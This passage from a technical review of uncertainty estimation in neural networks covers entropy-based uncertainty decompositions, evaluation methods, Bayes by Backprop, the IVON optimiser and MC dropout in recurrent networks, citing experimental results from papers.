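| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mean variance within draws | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Variance between draws | 0.16 | 0 |

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, connect the two splits through an approximation, where $\mu_k$ is the average probability of class $k$:

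$$I(y; w) \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_k)}{\mu_k}.$$

It gives 0.32 for the first pair of draws, while the exact value is 0.368. Dividing by $\mu_k$ matters for rare classes. If a class has an average probability of 0.01, its variance can't exceed 0.0099, but its term in the sum can reach almost 0.5.

With continuous outcomes, the variance split misses some disagreements between draws. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) points out that it uses only second moments. If one draw predicts a value of either −1 or 1 and another predicts a single peak around 0 with the same variance, the variance between their means is zero even though the distributions have different shapes. Mutual information detects this difference. The total and aleatoric entropies are harder to interpret because they depend on the units, so changing megawatts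 to kilowatts adds 6.9 nats to both.

Calibration can't show whether uncertainty has been split correctly into epistemic and aleatoric parts. *Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration with Finite-State Probabilistic RNNs* (Wang, Lawrence and Niepert, 2020) gives an example of two recurrent models that both predict probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 on average. Their calibration is identical, but by the formula one has no epistemic uncertainty and the other has 0.147 bits. The paper's networks have fixed weights and move at random between a finite number of hidden states, so the 0.147 bits measures how much predictions vary between paths, not uncertainty about the weights. The formula will split the uncertainty of any set of random predictions, whatever makes them differ.

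For whole sequences, Ulmer and colleagues average the uncertainties of the individual steps, which gives a usable score. Summing them would count the same disagreement many times. The two equally likely draws that predict 0.9 and 0.1 at each step would accumulate 18.4 nats over 50 steps, but the mutual information between the choice of draw and the whole sequence is at most $\log 2$, or 0.693 nats.

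Too few draws also distort the split. Suppose half of a posterior's probability is on weights that predict 0.9 and half on weights that predict 0.1. The epistemic uncertainty is then 0.368 nats. Two random draws agree half the time, which makes the estimate zero, so the average estimate from two draws is 0.184 nats. With ten draws, the average is 0.335 nats.

Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, identify a further limit: when predictions are confident, using few draws caps the share of total uncertainty that can be epistemic. With five draws and two classes, the epistemic share of a small total is largest when four draws are certain of one class and the fifth gives the other class some probability. If that probability is 0.1, the total is 0.098 nats, of which at most 0.033 nats can be epistemic. With unlimited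 draws, all of it could be. They also trained image classifiers of increasing size, and the epistemic share fell to about 20% in the largest. They think this limit explains only part of the fall. A small epistemic share from five confident networks is therefore weak evidence that the model has little left to learn.

### Indirect tests

Epistemic uncertainty has no true value to compare with, so researchers test whether an uncertainty score is useful for some task, most commonly out-of-distribution detection. They mix ordinary test inputs with inputs from another source and check whether the second group gets higher scores. They usually summarize the result with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random out-of-distribution input scores higher than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Researchers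 also use the area under the precision–recall curve, which, unlike AUROC, depends on the proportions of the two groups.

Error ranking tests whether the model is less certain where its loss is higher. Ulmer and colleagues measure this with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs of examples in which the more uncertain example has the higher loss, minus the share in which it has the lower loss.

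Selective prediction lets the model decline to answer the inputs it is most uncertain about. The score is the area under the curve of the error rate among answered inputs plotted against the fraction answered, and lower is better. Papers on selective prediction call this fraction "coverage", which is a different quantity from interval coverage.

Each test has limitations. AUROC and $\tau$ depend only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every uncertainty by a thousand changes neither. The selective-prediction area depends on accuracy as well as ranking quality. A model that errs on 1% of inputs and ranks the inputs at random has an area of 0.010, which is better than the 0.021 of a model that errs on 20% and ranks them perfectly.

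None of the tests isolates epistemic uncertainty, either. Many errors are due to noise, so total uncertainty may rank errors better than a perfectly accurate epistemic score would. Out-of-distribution detection seems to be a more direct test, but success at it doesn't prove that a score measures epistemic uncertainty. Christensen and colleagues held back three image classes from training to serve as unfamiliar inputs, and often found that the aleatoric part of the uncertainty detected them better than the epistemic part.

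The best score also depends on which mistakes matter. Toure and Stephens tested selective prediction on photographs of diabetic eye disease, counting only cases where the model mistook a serious grade for a safe one. Ranking by uncertainty about the serious grades reduced the area under the risk curve by 34.7% compared with ranking by mutual information.

### The dispute over the entropy split

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. If every probability of a "yes" between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, the usual way to represent complete ignorance, the mutual information is only 0.19 nats. If the probability must be exactly 0 or exactly 1, and both are equally plausible, it is 0.69 nats, although more is known. They also object to adding aleatoric and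 epistemic uncertainty, because the aleatoric part is only the model's current estimate and changes as the model learns. In three of their four experiments with growing training sets, that estimate started high and fell, although the noise in the data stayed the same.

Alamri and colleagues reply that the choice of loss determines the right measure. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues similarly that entropy is the right measure when the loss is the NLL, and variance when it is squared error. One objection from Wimmer and colleagues was that mutual information changes when a distribution over probabilities shifts without changing its width. Moving a uniform distribution from the range 0.45–0.85 to 0.3–0.7 lowers mutual information from 0.030 to 0.027 nats but leaves the variance unchanged. Under the NLL this is reasonable, because an error of a given size increases the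 loss more near 0 or 1. The reply is convincing about shifts. On ignorance, one can add that when the probability is known to be either 0 or 1, a single outcome reveals which, so mutual information correctly measures how much there is to learn from that outcome, although this is still different from measuring how little the model knows.

A second criticism concerns the word "reducible". In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case in which every training label is a fair coin toss, while the label at one unvisited input equals a hidden bit. The mutual information at that input stays at $\log 2$ no matter how much training data is added, but one observation there reduces it to zero. A forecaster trained only on mild winters could face much the same problem in a severe one. Young concludes that reducibility depends on where new data can come from. Alamri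 and colleagues report that Sale and colleagues (2026) defend the aleatoric–epistemic distinction on similar grounds, saying that what counts as reducible depends on the stated set-up, including the available features and model class.

Alamri and colleagues agree, and show the effect of model class in an experiment where they knew the true probabilities. Networks with one or two hidden units were more uncertain than they should have been, and more data didn't help, so the excess looked aleatoric. Wider networks didn't have this excess. In another test, a network trained on little data was overconfident, and more data brought it closer to the truth while making it more uncertain. Checking that uncertainty falls as the training set grows is therefore not a reliable test of an epistemic measure, though papers often present such a fall as a sign of a good one.

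Young also criticises using a deep ensemble (several networks trained from different random starts) to estimate epistemic uncertainty. In one case that Young analyses, the networks fit their training data exactly, and their disagreement is variation left over from the random starts. Doubling the scale of the starting weights quadruples the variance of this disagreement. This criticism is less damaging from a Bayesian point of view, because a posterior's spread also comes from its prior where the data provide no information. But the starting scale then needs as much justification as a prior.

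The correlation often found between the two estimated parts isn't enough to show that the split fails, though some researchers treat it as evidence that it does. Toure and Stephens cite a proof by de Jong and colleagues (2026) that valid estimators must be correlated.

Some practical results also favour mutual information, which is partly why *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) keeps using it while acknowledging its drawbacks. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* found that mutual information was a poor estimate of how far a model's uncertainty would eventually fall with unlimited data, even in simple models with exact posteriors. But it worked better than total entropy for choosing which examples to label next. The suggested explanation is that it tracks how much the next observation will reveal about the weights, which is what matters for that choice.

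Across their experiments, Toure and Stephens found that the quality of the posterior approximation affected the uncertainty scores at least as much as the choice of formula, so the formula may not be the main source of error.

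## Gaussian weight distributions trained by backpropagation

The simplest substitute for the posterior gives each weight its own Gaussian, independent of all the others:

$$q(w) = \prod_i N(w_i;\, \mu_i, \sigma_i^2).$$

A distribution fitted to the posterior in this way is a variational distribution, and one that treats every weight as independent is a mean-field approximation. Independence keeps the number of parameters manageable. One 650-by-650 matrix in an LSTM has 422,500 weights, and mean-field training learns a mean and a standard deviation for each, or 845,000 parameters. A Gaussian that allowed correlations between every pair of these weights would add about 89 billion covariances.

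### The price of one weight

The ELBO, introduced above as a lower bound on $\log p(D)$, also measures how well $q$ fits. Putting Bayes' rule into the KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w \mid D)\big) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q(w) - \log p(D \mid w) - \log p(w)\big] + \log p(D).$$

The expectation is the ELBO with its sign reversed, so

$$\log p(D) = \mathrm{ELBO} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w \mid D)\big).$$

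The left side doesn't depend on $q$, so any change in $q$ that raises the ELBO lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount, even though neither $\log p(D)$ nor the divergence can be computed.

The penalty inside the ELBO has a simple form when both distributions are Gaussian. For one weight with a $N(0,1)$ prior,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = -\log \sigma + \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1).$$

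With $q = N(0.5, 0.1^2)$, the KL divergence is $2.30 - 0.37 = 1.93$ nats. Moving the mean away from zero accounts for only 0.125 of that, and the rest comes from $q$ being narrower than the prior. In the one-weight series from the first section, if the squares of the past values sum to 99 and the products $y_t y_{t-1}$ sum to 50, this $q$ is the exact posterior, so the ELBO reaches its maximum, $\log p(D)$, despite the KL penalty.

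Hinton and van Camp interpreted the penalty as the length of a message. A sender who knows the correct outputs picks precise weights at random from $q$, transmits them in a code based on the prior, and then transmits the network's errors. The receiver can rerun the training, recover $q$, and work out which random bits the sender used to pick the weights. Since the receiver gets these bits as well, the sender subtracts them from the message length. The length left for the weights is, on average, the KL divergence, which is 2.8 bits for the weight above. A vague weight takes few bits to send, but the errors then take more.

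### From exact integrals to sampled weights

Hinton and van Camp could compute the expected squared error exactly because their network had one hidden layer and linear outputs. They trained its 521 weights on only 105 peptide molecules. On 420 other molecules, its squared error was 0.286 times that of always guessing the mean. This ratio was 0.967 for the same network trained without noise or a penalty, and 0.317 when it was trained with weight decay, the ordinary penalty on squared weights.

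Hinton and van Camp also met a problem that still recurs. When they applied the full penalty from the start, the weights soon contained almost no information, and the network predicted the average for every molecule. They avoided this by multiplying the penalty by 0.05 at first and raising the factor to 1 in stages. But the useless solution had the lowest total loss of any they found, so the schedule steered training away from the optimum of their own objective.

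Graves (2011), in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks*, sampled weights from $q$ instead of computing exact integrals, which works for almost any network that backpropagation can train. The gradient for each mean is the ordinary gradient, averaged over weight draws. The gradient for each variance is half the expected second derivative of the loss. Second derivatives take a lot of computation in a large network, so Graves used squared first derivatives instead, which biases the result unless the network models the data perfectly.

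Graves's test already used a recurrent network, with LSTM layers and 139,536 weights, to transcribe speech into phonemes. Training sampled the weights once per sequence. The network's error rate was 23.8%, compared with 27.1% for the same network trained by maximum likelihood.

### Bayes by Backprop

Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, removed the bias by writing each weight as a function of separate noise:

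$$w = \mu + \sigma \circ \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, I), \qquad \sigma = \log(1 + e^{\rho}).$$

The distribution of $\varepsilon$ doesn't depend on $\mu$ or $\sigma$, so backpropagation can differentiate through the draw. The last formula, the softplus function, keeps $\sigma$ positive whatever value $\rho$ takes. With a $N(0,1)$ prior, one update of the method, called Bayes by Backprop, works as follows:

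1. Draw $\varepsilon$ and compute $w$.
2. Run the network with these weights and backpropagate to get $g$, the gradient of the NLL with respect to $w$.
3. Add the gradient of the penalty, which gives $g + \mu$ for the mean and $g\,\varepsilon + \sigma - 1/\sigma$ for the standard deviation.
4. Multiply the second gradient by $1/(1 + e^{-\rho})$ to convert it into a gradient for $\rho$, then update $\mu$ and $\rho$.

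Ordinary training computes the same $g$, so the method needs little new code.

In the one-weight series, $g = 99w - 50$. When $q$ is the exact posterior, a draw of $\varepsilon = 1$ gives $w = 0.6$ and $g = 9.4$, so the gradients are 9.9 for the mean and −0.5 for the standard deviation. A draw of $\varepsilon = -1$ gives gradients of −9.9 and 0.5. The gradients from the two draws cancel, as they should, but either draw alone would move the mean. This noise persists at the optimum, so training has to suppress it with small steps or more draws.

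Blundell and colleagues also estimated the penalty from the sampled weights, as $\log q(w) - \log p(w)$. The prior then needs no closed-form KL divergence, and they chose a mixture of two Gaussians centred on zero:

$$p(w) = \prod_j \big[\pi N(w_j;\, 0, \sigma_1^2) + (1-\pi) N(w_j;\, 0, \sigma_2^2)\big], \qquad \sigma_1 > \sigma_2.$$

The narrow component holds most weights close to zero, while the wide one lets a few grow large. The choice mattered a great deal. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, feedforward networks with two hidden layers had these test error rates:

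| Units per layer | No regularisation | Dropout | Bayes by Backprop, one Gaussian | Bayes by Backprop, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.83% | 1.51% | 1.82% | 1.36% |
| 800 | 1.84% | 1.33% | 1.99% | 1.34% |
| 1200 | 1.88% | 1.36% | 2.04% | 1.32% |

With a single Gaussian prior, Bayes by Backprop was no better than unregularised training, and it was worse in the larger networks. It matched dropout only when the prior was a mixture of a narrow and a wide Gaussian. Blundell and colleagues tried standard deviations between about 0.0003 and 0.0025 for the narrow component. The default in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, is 0.1, with 1.5 for the wide component. This prior pulls weights towards zero much less strongly, so two networks trained with Bayes by Backprop may be regularised quite differently.

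For numerical outcomes, the original method also fixes the noise variance in advance. *On weight and variance uncertainty in neural networks for regression tasks* (Monemi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) gives this variance its own distribution and trains it in the same way. In the paper's simulations, this reduced prediction error and improved coverage of the true curve.

### The recurrent version

Fortunato and colleagues adapted Bayes by Backprop to truncated backpropagation through time. Suppose the training sequences form $B$ minibatches, each cut along its length into $C$ pieces. For piece $c$ of minibatch $b$, the loss is

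$$\mathcal{L}_{b,c} = -\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(y^{(b,c)} \mid x^{(b,c)}, s_{\text{prev}}, w)\big] + \frac{1}{BC}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p),$$

where $s_{\text{prev}}$ is the recurrent state carried over from the previous piece. As explained earlier, training takes a new weight draw for every piece, shared by all the sequences in the minibatch, and passes no gradients back to the piece before. Otherwise each update follows the four steps of Bayes by Backprop, with only $1/(BC)$ of the penalty's gradient added in step 3. With 10 minibatches of 50 pieces each, that is 1/500 of the penalty per update.

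The paper's algorithm listing also divides the data gradient by $B$, which makes the penalty $B$ times heavier relative to the data than in the loss above. This is wrong if $B$ is the number of minibatches, as the paper defines it, but correct if $B$ is the number of sequences that run in parallel and together make up the whole training text.

### Posterior sharpening

Fortunato and colleagues then added a refinement that adjusts the weights to each minibatch. They call it posterior sharpening. It first draws weights $\varphi$ from the usual Gaussian and computes the gradient $g_\varphi$ of the minibatch's NLL. Then it shifts the draw downhill and adds a little more noise:

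$$w \sim N(\varphi - \eta \circ g_\varphi,\; \sigma_0^2 I).$$

Training learns a separate step size $\eta$ for each weight. The matching prior is $N(\varphi, \sigma_0^2 I)$, which expects no shift, so the shift costs an extra KL penalty of

$$\frac{\|\eta \circ g_\varphi\|^2}{2\sigma_0^2}.$$

With their setting of $\sigma_0 = 0.02$, moving one weight by 0.01 incurs a penalty of 0.125 nats, and moving it by 0.02 incurs 0.5. For small steps, a shift improves the log-likelihood by about $\eta g^2$ per weight. The net gain is largest at $\eta = \sigma_0^2 = 0.0004$, beyond which the penalty grows faster than the improvement.

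The gradient $g_\varphi$ depends on the correct next words. This is harmless in training, but in a test it means that the weights have already been adjusted to the answers. Fortunato and colleagues therefore include the extra penalty in the test score. The same inequality that gives the ELBO also gives

$$\log \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \varphi)\, dw \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y \mid x, w)\big] - \mathrm{KL},$$

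where the expectation on the right uses the shifted weights. The left side is the score of a predictor that averages over unshifted weights and never sees the answers. Its log-likelihood is at least the reported value, so its perplexity is at most the reported one. The bound applies to the joint probability of all the words in a minibatch. A predictor that averages its draws separately at each word, without reweighting them by their earlier success, has no such guarantee.

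### Results on text and captions

The main test, now mostly of historical interest, was next-word prediction on the Penn Treebank with two LSTM layers of 650 units each. The last column shows results with dynamic evaluation, in which the network continues to train on test text it has already processed.

| Training method | Test perplexity | With dynamic evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 114.5 | – |
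| Ordinary dropout | 82.1 | 77.1 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 75.5 | 70.7 |
| With posterior sharpening | at most 74.8 | at most 69.8 |

The Bayesian network's perplexity is 8% lower than the dropout network's, a difference of 0.084 nats per word. Sharpening contributes only another 0.009 nats. It helped more early in training. After one pass through the data, perplexity was 227 with sharpening and 258 without. The comparison with dropout somewhat favours the Bayesian network, because Fortunato and colleagues searched over 27 settings of its mixture prior but took the dropout results from earlier publications.

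They also retrained an image-captioning model, replacing dropout in its LSTM with Bayes by Backprop. Perplexity fell from 8.3 to 8.1, BLEU rose from 28.8 to 30.2, and CIDEr, a measure of agreement with several human captions, rose from 89.8 to 96.0.

The extra computation slowed training to 0.7 times the original network's speed in unoptimised code, and to 0.4 times with sharpening, which needs a second gradient for every minibatch.

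After training, they ranked the weights by $|\mu|/\sigma$ and set the lowest to zero. They could remove about 80% of the weights with little effect on perplexity. Blundell and colleagues had removed 95% of the weights from a digit classifier, and its error rose only from 1.24% to 1.29%. This redundancy is unsurprising given the penalty. The two LSTM layers have about 6.8 million weights, so a penalty of 1.93 nats per weight would total 13 million nats. Guessing uniformly among the 10,000 vocabulary words gives a loss of only 8.6 million nats over the whole training text of about 930,000 words. Most weights therefore have to stay close to the prior. In Graves's speech network, the average penalty was 0.53 bits per weight, and after pruning had removed five-sixths of the weights, the rest averaged 3.19 bits.

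### Regularisation or useful uncertainty

The perplexity of 75.5 comes from a single network with every weight fixed at its mean. Fortunato and colleagues also tried averaging over weight draws. More draws helped, but the average didn't significantly beat the mean weights. A fixed network represents no epistemic uncertainty, so the gain over dropout must come from the weight distribution's effect on training.

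A second-order expansion shows one way this can happen:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\mu + \sigma \circ \varepsilon)\big] \approx L(\mu) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \sigma_i^2\, \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i^2}.$$

Training with noisy weights penalises curvature in the loss, so it favours weight settings where small changes barely affect the loss. Such settings often generalise better, and the benefit remains after the noise is switched off.

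Graves's experiments show roughly how much each change contributed to the gain. Adding noise with the same fixed spread to every weight, without any penalty, reduced the phoneme error rate from 27.1% to 25.4%. Adding a Gaussian prior reduced it to 24.7%, and learning a separate spread for each weight reduced it to 23.8%. About three-quarters of the improvement therefore came without the network learning which weights were uncertain. The MNIST results are consistent with this, because changing only the prior determined whether Bayes by Backprop was useful. Even in Fortunato and colleagues' test on reversed text, using the mean weights alone produced most of the increase in uncertainty seen with averaging.

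The learned spreads may still be useful despite these results, because perplexity scores one word at a time, and such tests are poor at revealing the value of a weight distribution. Blundell and colleagues found a clearer benefit in a simulated task where a program decides whether to eat mushrooms, some of them poisonous. Choosing by the average of two weight draws made the program explore from the start, and it soon made almost no mistakes. Another program, which always took the action with the best predicted reward, ate nothing for the first 1,000 steps.

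### What independent Gaussians lose

Suppose two inputs almost always have the same value. The data then determine the sum of their weights but constrain the difference only weakly. If each weight has a posterior variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.95, the sum has variance 0.1 and the difference has variance 3.9. The best mean-field fit gives each weight a variance of $1 - 0.95^2 = 0.0975$, so it gives both the sum and the difference a variance of 0.195.

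Each weight's own variance is a tenth of the correct value. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025), a comparison of methods for Bayesian regression, reports that this underestimation grows with the correlation. When the two inputs are equal, as in training, the predictive variance from the weights is nearly twice the correct value. When they have opposite signs, it is a twentieth of the correct value. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) finds the same pattern in linear regression, with too much variance on familiar data and too little on unfamiliar data. Similar effects have been observed in neural networks, though without a general proof. A forecasting model whose inputs usually rise and fall together is therefore overconfident when that relationship breaks down.

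MacKay had already told Hinton and van Camp that the correlations in an ordinarily trained network are significant. They replied that training with independent noise might find a different region of weights, where independence does less harm, because the cost function penalizes correlated noise too heavily.

*Liberty or Depth* (Farquhar, Smith and Gal, 2020) gives a stronger reply. It proves several results indicating that a deep mean-field network can represent much the same distributions over functions as a shallower network with correlated weights. Two linear layers show why. If the weights $a$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are independent, the products $a b_1$ and $a b_2$ are still correlated, because both contain $a$. When all three weights have mean 1 and the same small variance, the correlation is about 0.5. The paper supports the theory with sampled posteriors in small networks and with comparisons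 of independent and correlated Gaussians in large ones.

It's less clear how much this helps a recurrent network. Unrolling one over 50 steps produces 50 layers, but they all share one set of means and variances, so training has no more freedom to choose which correlations appear. Stacking separate recurrent layers does add that freedom. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* takes another approach, using low-rank factors to build correlations into the weight distribution itself.

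Gradient noise is a separate difficulty, and recurrence limits the ways to reduce it. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification in machine learning* (2025) names two usual remedies. The local reparametrisation trick samples a layer's outputs instead of its weights, with new noise for each example. Applying it at every time step would amount to redrawing the weights each time, which would break the shared-draw rule. Flipout randomly flips the signs of the weight noise for each example, so that a minibatch contains many different perturbations. It is compatible with the rule as long as each sequence keeps the same signs throughout.

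Scaling the penalty also changes the learned distribution. Multiplying it by 0.05, as Hinton and van Camp did at the start of training, is equivalent to counting the data 20 times. In the one-weight series, this would shrink the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.022. Blundell and colleagues kept the total penalty correct but divided it unevenly among minibatches, giving half to the first in each pass, a quarter to the second, and so on. Practitioners who reduce the total penalty to improve predictions are no longer approximating the original posterior.

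### Variational optimisers

More recent work keeps the independent Gaussians and changes how training finds them. The leading example is IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), which Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, designed as a replacement for Adam and AdamW, the standard optimisers. Those already keep a running average of squared gradients to scale the step for each weight. IVON keeps a running estimate $h$ of the loss's curvature, and uses it both to scale the steps and to set the spread:

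$$\hat h = \hat g\, \frac{w - \mu}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda (h + \delta)}}.$$

Here $\hat g$ is the gradient of the average loss at the sampled weights, $\lambda$ is normally the number of training examples, and $\delta$ is the weight decay, which serves as the prior. In the one-weight series, $\lambda \hat h$ averages 99 over draws, $\lambda\delta$ is 1, and the formula gives the correct $\sigma = 0.1$. The method does not use separate gradient descent on $\sigma$.

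This made a large difference in an image test where IVON and Bayes by Backprop started from the same distribution. Bayes by Backprop had an NLL of 0.289 and an ECE of 0.053, no better than ordinary training, which had 0.288 and 0.040. IVON had an NLL of 0.219 and an ECE of 0.008. A deep ensemble of five networks had a lower NLL than IVON, at 0.198. Since IVON and Bayes by Backprop both fit independent Gaussians, Bayes by Backprop's poor results in large networks are probably due in large part to its optimisation.

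Shen and colleagues also used IVON to train GPT-2, a transformer language model, from scratch. The largest version, with 773 million weights, had a validation perplexity of 12.6, compared with 13.0 when trained with AdamW. They describe IVON's computational demands as nearly identical to AdamW's, but the smallest version took 18.5 hours to train with IVON and 15.0 with AdamW.

In their experiments, averaging predictions over weight draws clearly helped on images. In one network that sorted photographs into 100 classes, 64 draws reduced the NLL from 1.284 at the mean weights to 0.912, and the ECE from 0.152 to 0.021, while accuracy barely changed. For GPT-2, averaging helped only with more than eight draws.

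Averaging over weight draws didn't help in the recurrent tests, which used a small network of gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM, with 2 million weights. On news classification, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) was 0.233 with the mean weights and 0.231 when averaged over 64 draws, both much better than the 0.386 from ordinary gradient descent. On film reviews, averaging raised the NLL from 0.428 to 0.568 and lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 87.7%.

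In the third recurrent test, judging whether sentences are grammatical, the network trained with IVON had almost certainly stopped using its input, which is the collapse Hinton and van Camp described. Its accuracy was 68.54% in every run, and its NLL was 0.623. Giving every sentence a 68.54% probability of being grammatical would produce the same NLL if that were the true share of grammatical sentences. IVON had the best accuracy, NLL and ECE of the three optimisers, but its low ECE means little if the network ignored its input.

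By 2026, most work with IVON concerned transformers. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) uses IVON for fine-tuning. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) lowers $\lambda$ to make the weight draws differ more, so that a language model produces more varied attempts during reinforcement learning. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) reduces IVON's perplexity on GPT-2 by correcting its gradients, but tripling the batch size gives similar results for the same computation.

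IVON can still be hard to tune. In one of Shen and colleagues' ten-class image tests, accuracy was 92.7% when $h$ started at 0.5 and 9.9%, no better than guessing, when it started at 0.001. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that IVON diverged in 14 of 20 runs on a network with 83 weights and 200 training examples, even with settings chosen by exhaustive search. This is a single problem, chosen by a competitor and far smaller than those IVON was built for, but it is close in size to many forecasting problems, where data are scarce and uncertainty about the weights matters most.

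## Dropout as an approximate weight distribution

At each training step, dropout sets each unit to zero with probability $p$, the dropout rate. This makes the network random without the extra parameters that Bayes by Backprop needs. Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012 to reduce overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that training with dropout also fits a variational distribution to the weights, so a network trained this way is already an approximate Bayesian network.

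### From dropped units to random weights

A unit affects the next layer only through its own row of the weight matrix, so switching off the unit is the same as setting that row to zero. In their paper on recurrent networks, Gal and Ghahramani give each row $w_k$ a mixture of two narrow Gaussians:

$$q(w_k) = p\,N(w_k;\, 0,\, \sigma^2 I) + (1-p)\,N(w_k;\, m_k,\, \sigma^2 I).$$

The row is close to zero with probability $p$ and otherwise close to a learned mean $m_k$. The means are the network's ordinary weights, while $p$ and the small $\sigma$ are fixed in advance. The weights in a row are all close to zero at the same time, so they are correlated, unlike those of a mean-field Gaussian.

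Training maximises the ELBO. One random mask per training example is enough to estimate the expected log-likelihood, which gives the ordinary dropout loss. For a row of $K$ weights with $N(0,1)$ priors, and mixture components that barely overlap, the KL penalty is

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{1-p}{2}\|m_k\|^2 + \frac{K}{2}\big(\sigma^2 - 1 - \log\sigma^2\big) - H(p),$$

where $H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$. With $p$ and $\sigma$ fixed, only the first part depends on the learned means, so the loss is

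$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \hat w_i) + \frac{1-p}{2}\sum_k \|m_k\|^2,$$

where $\hat w_i$ is the masked network for example $i$. This is dropout plus weight decay. The strength of the weight decay corresponds to the width of the prior. With 10,000 examples and a rate of 0.5, the standard Gaussian prior means adding 0.000025 times the squared weights to the average loss per example.

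Standard practice is to turn dropout off for prediction and multiply each $m_k$ by $1-p$, which gives the mean weights. MC dropout instead leaves dropout on and averages the predictions from several passes, each using a new random draw of the weights.

Gal and Ghahramani found that MC dropout had a better log-likelihood on ten regression datasets than Graves's variational method and another approximation, probabilistic backpropagation. But they trained the dropout networks for ten times as many passes through the data. On Boston house prices, the average log-likelihood was −2.46 with dropout and −2.59 with the dropout rate set to zero.

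The spread also depends on the type of unit. In an extrapolation of a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide, the spread kept growing away from the data with rectified linear units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged, but stayed bounded with tanh units. An LSTM is likely to behave like the tanh network. Each entry of its hidden state lies between −1 and 1, so a linear output layer can produce only a limited range of values, however unfamiliar the input.

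### Masks in a recurrent network

Under the shared-draw rule, each sequence in a recurrent network gets one random dropout mask for the inputs, one for the recurrent connections and one for the outputs, and all three stay the same at every step. Earlier methods drew new masks at each step and did not apply dropout to the recurrent connections, because researchers had found that noise there built up and drowned out the signal.

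Drawing a new mask at each time step harms a plain recurrent network because information is unlikely to survive many masks. If a unit carries information forward through its own recurrent connection and the dropout rate is 0.25, the information survives 20 new masks with probability $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%. With one shared mask, three-quarters of the units can carry information through the whole sequence.

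An LSTM allows two ways of placing the masks. One can stack its eight weight matrices into a single matrix $W$ and compute all the gates from

$$[\,x_t \circ z_x,\;\; h_{t-1} \circ z_h\,]\; W,$$

where $z_x$ and $z_h$ are the input and recurrent masks. Gal and Ghahramani call this the tied version, because a dropped unit disappears from the three gates and the candidate $g_t$ together. In the untied version, each of the eight matrices has its own mask, so the forget gate may receive a unit that the input gate does not. The two versions are the same network when dropout is off, but they represent different weight distributions. At a recurrent rate of 0.3, 30% of hidden units disappear from all four places at once in the tied version, compared with 0.8% in the untied one.

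The same reasoning applies to word vectors. A language model stores one vector per vocabulary word as a row of an embedding matrix. With 10,000 words and 650 entries per vector, this matrix has 6.5 million weights, nearly as many as two LSTM layers of 650 units. Embedding dropout sets whole rows to zero. Every occurrence of a word uses the same row, so in "the dog and the cat" either both occurrences of "the" are dropped or neither is. Dropping only one would amount to changing the weights partway through the sentence.

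### The Penn Treebank results

Gal and Ghahramani tested these masks on next-word prediction with two-layer LSTMs. The results are now of historical interest:

| Method | Test perplexity, 650 units per layer | Test perplexity, 1,500 units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout, early stopping | 121.7 | 127.4 |
| Earlier dropout, new masks at each step | 82.7 | 78.4 |
| Shared masks, tied, mean weights | 79.7 | 75.0 |
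| Shared masks, tied, 1,000 passes | 79.0 | 74.1 |
| Shared masks, untied, mean weights | 79.7 | 75.2 |
| Shared masks, untied, 1,000 passes | 78.6 | 73.4 |

For the large network with untied masks, the change in training reduced the loss by 0.042 nats per word, and averaging over passes reduced it by another 0.024. Untied masks were better than tied masks only with averaging, and training with them was slower, at 1,600 words per second against 2,400. Averaging ten separately trained networks, each with MC dropout, lowered the perplexity to 68.7. In the smaller network, Bayes by Backprop later reached a perplexity of 75.5 using only its mean weights, better than dropout's 78.6 with 1,000 passes.

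The table doesn't isolate the effect of sharing masks, because the new method also added recurrent dropout, embedding dropout and tuned weight decay. *Variational Inference-Based Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks for Slot Filling* (Qi, Liu and Tejedor, 2020) doesn't isolate it either, because its baseline had no recurrent dropout. When labelling the words in airline enquiries, an LSTM with shared masks had an average F-score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 93.87, compared with 92.42 for the baseline.

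Gal and Ghahramani measured perplexity and, on film reviews, prediction error. They did not test their LSTMs' uncertainty estimates, leaving that to future work.

### Shared masks and new masks compared

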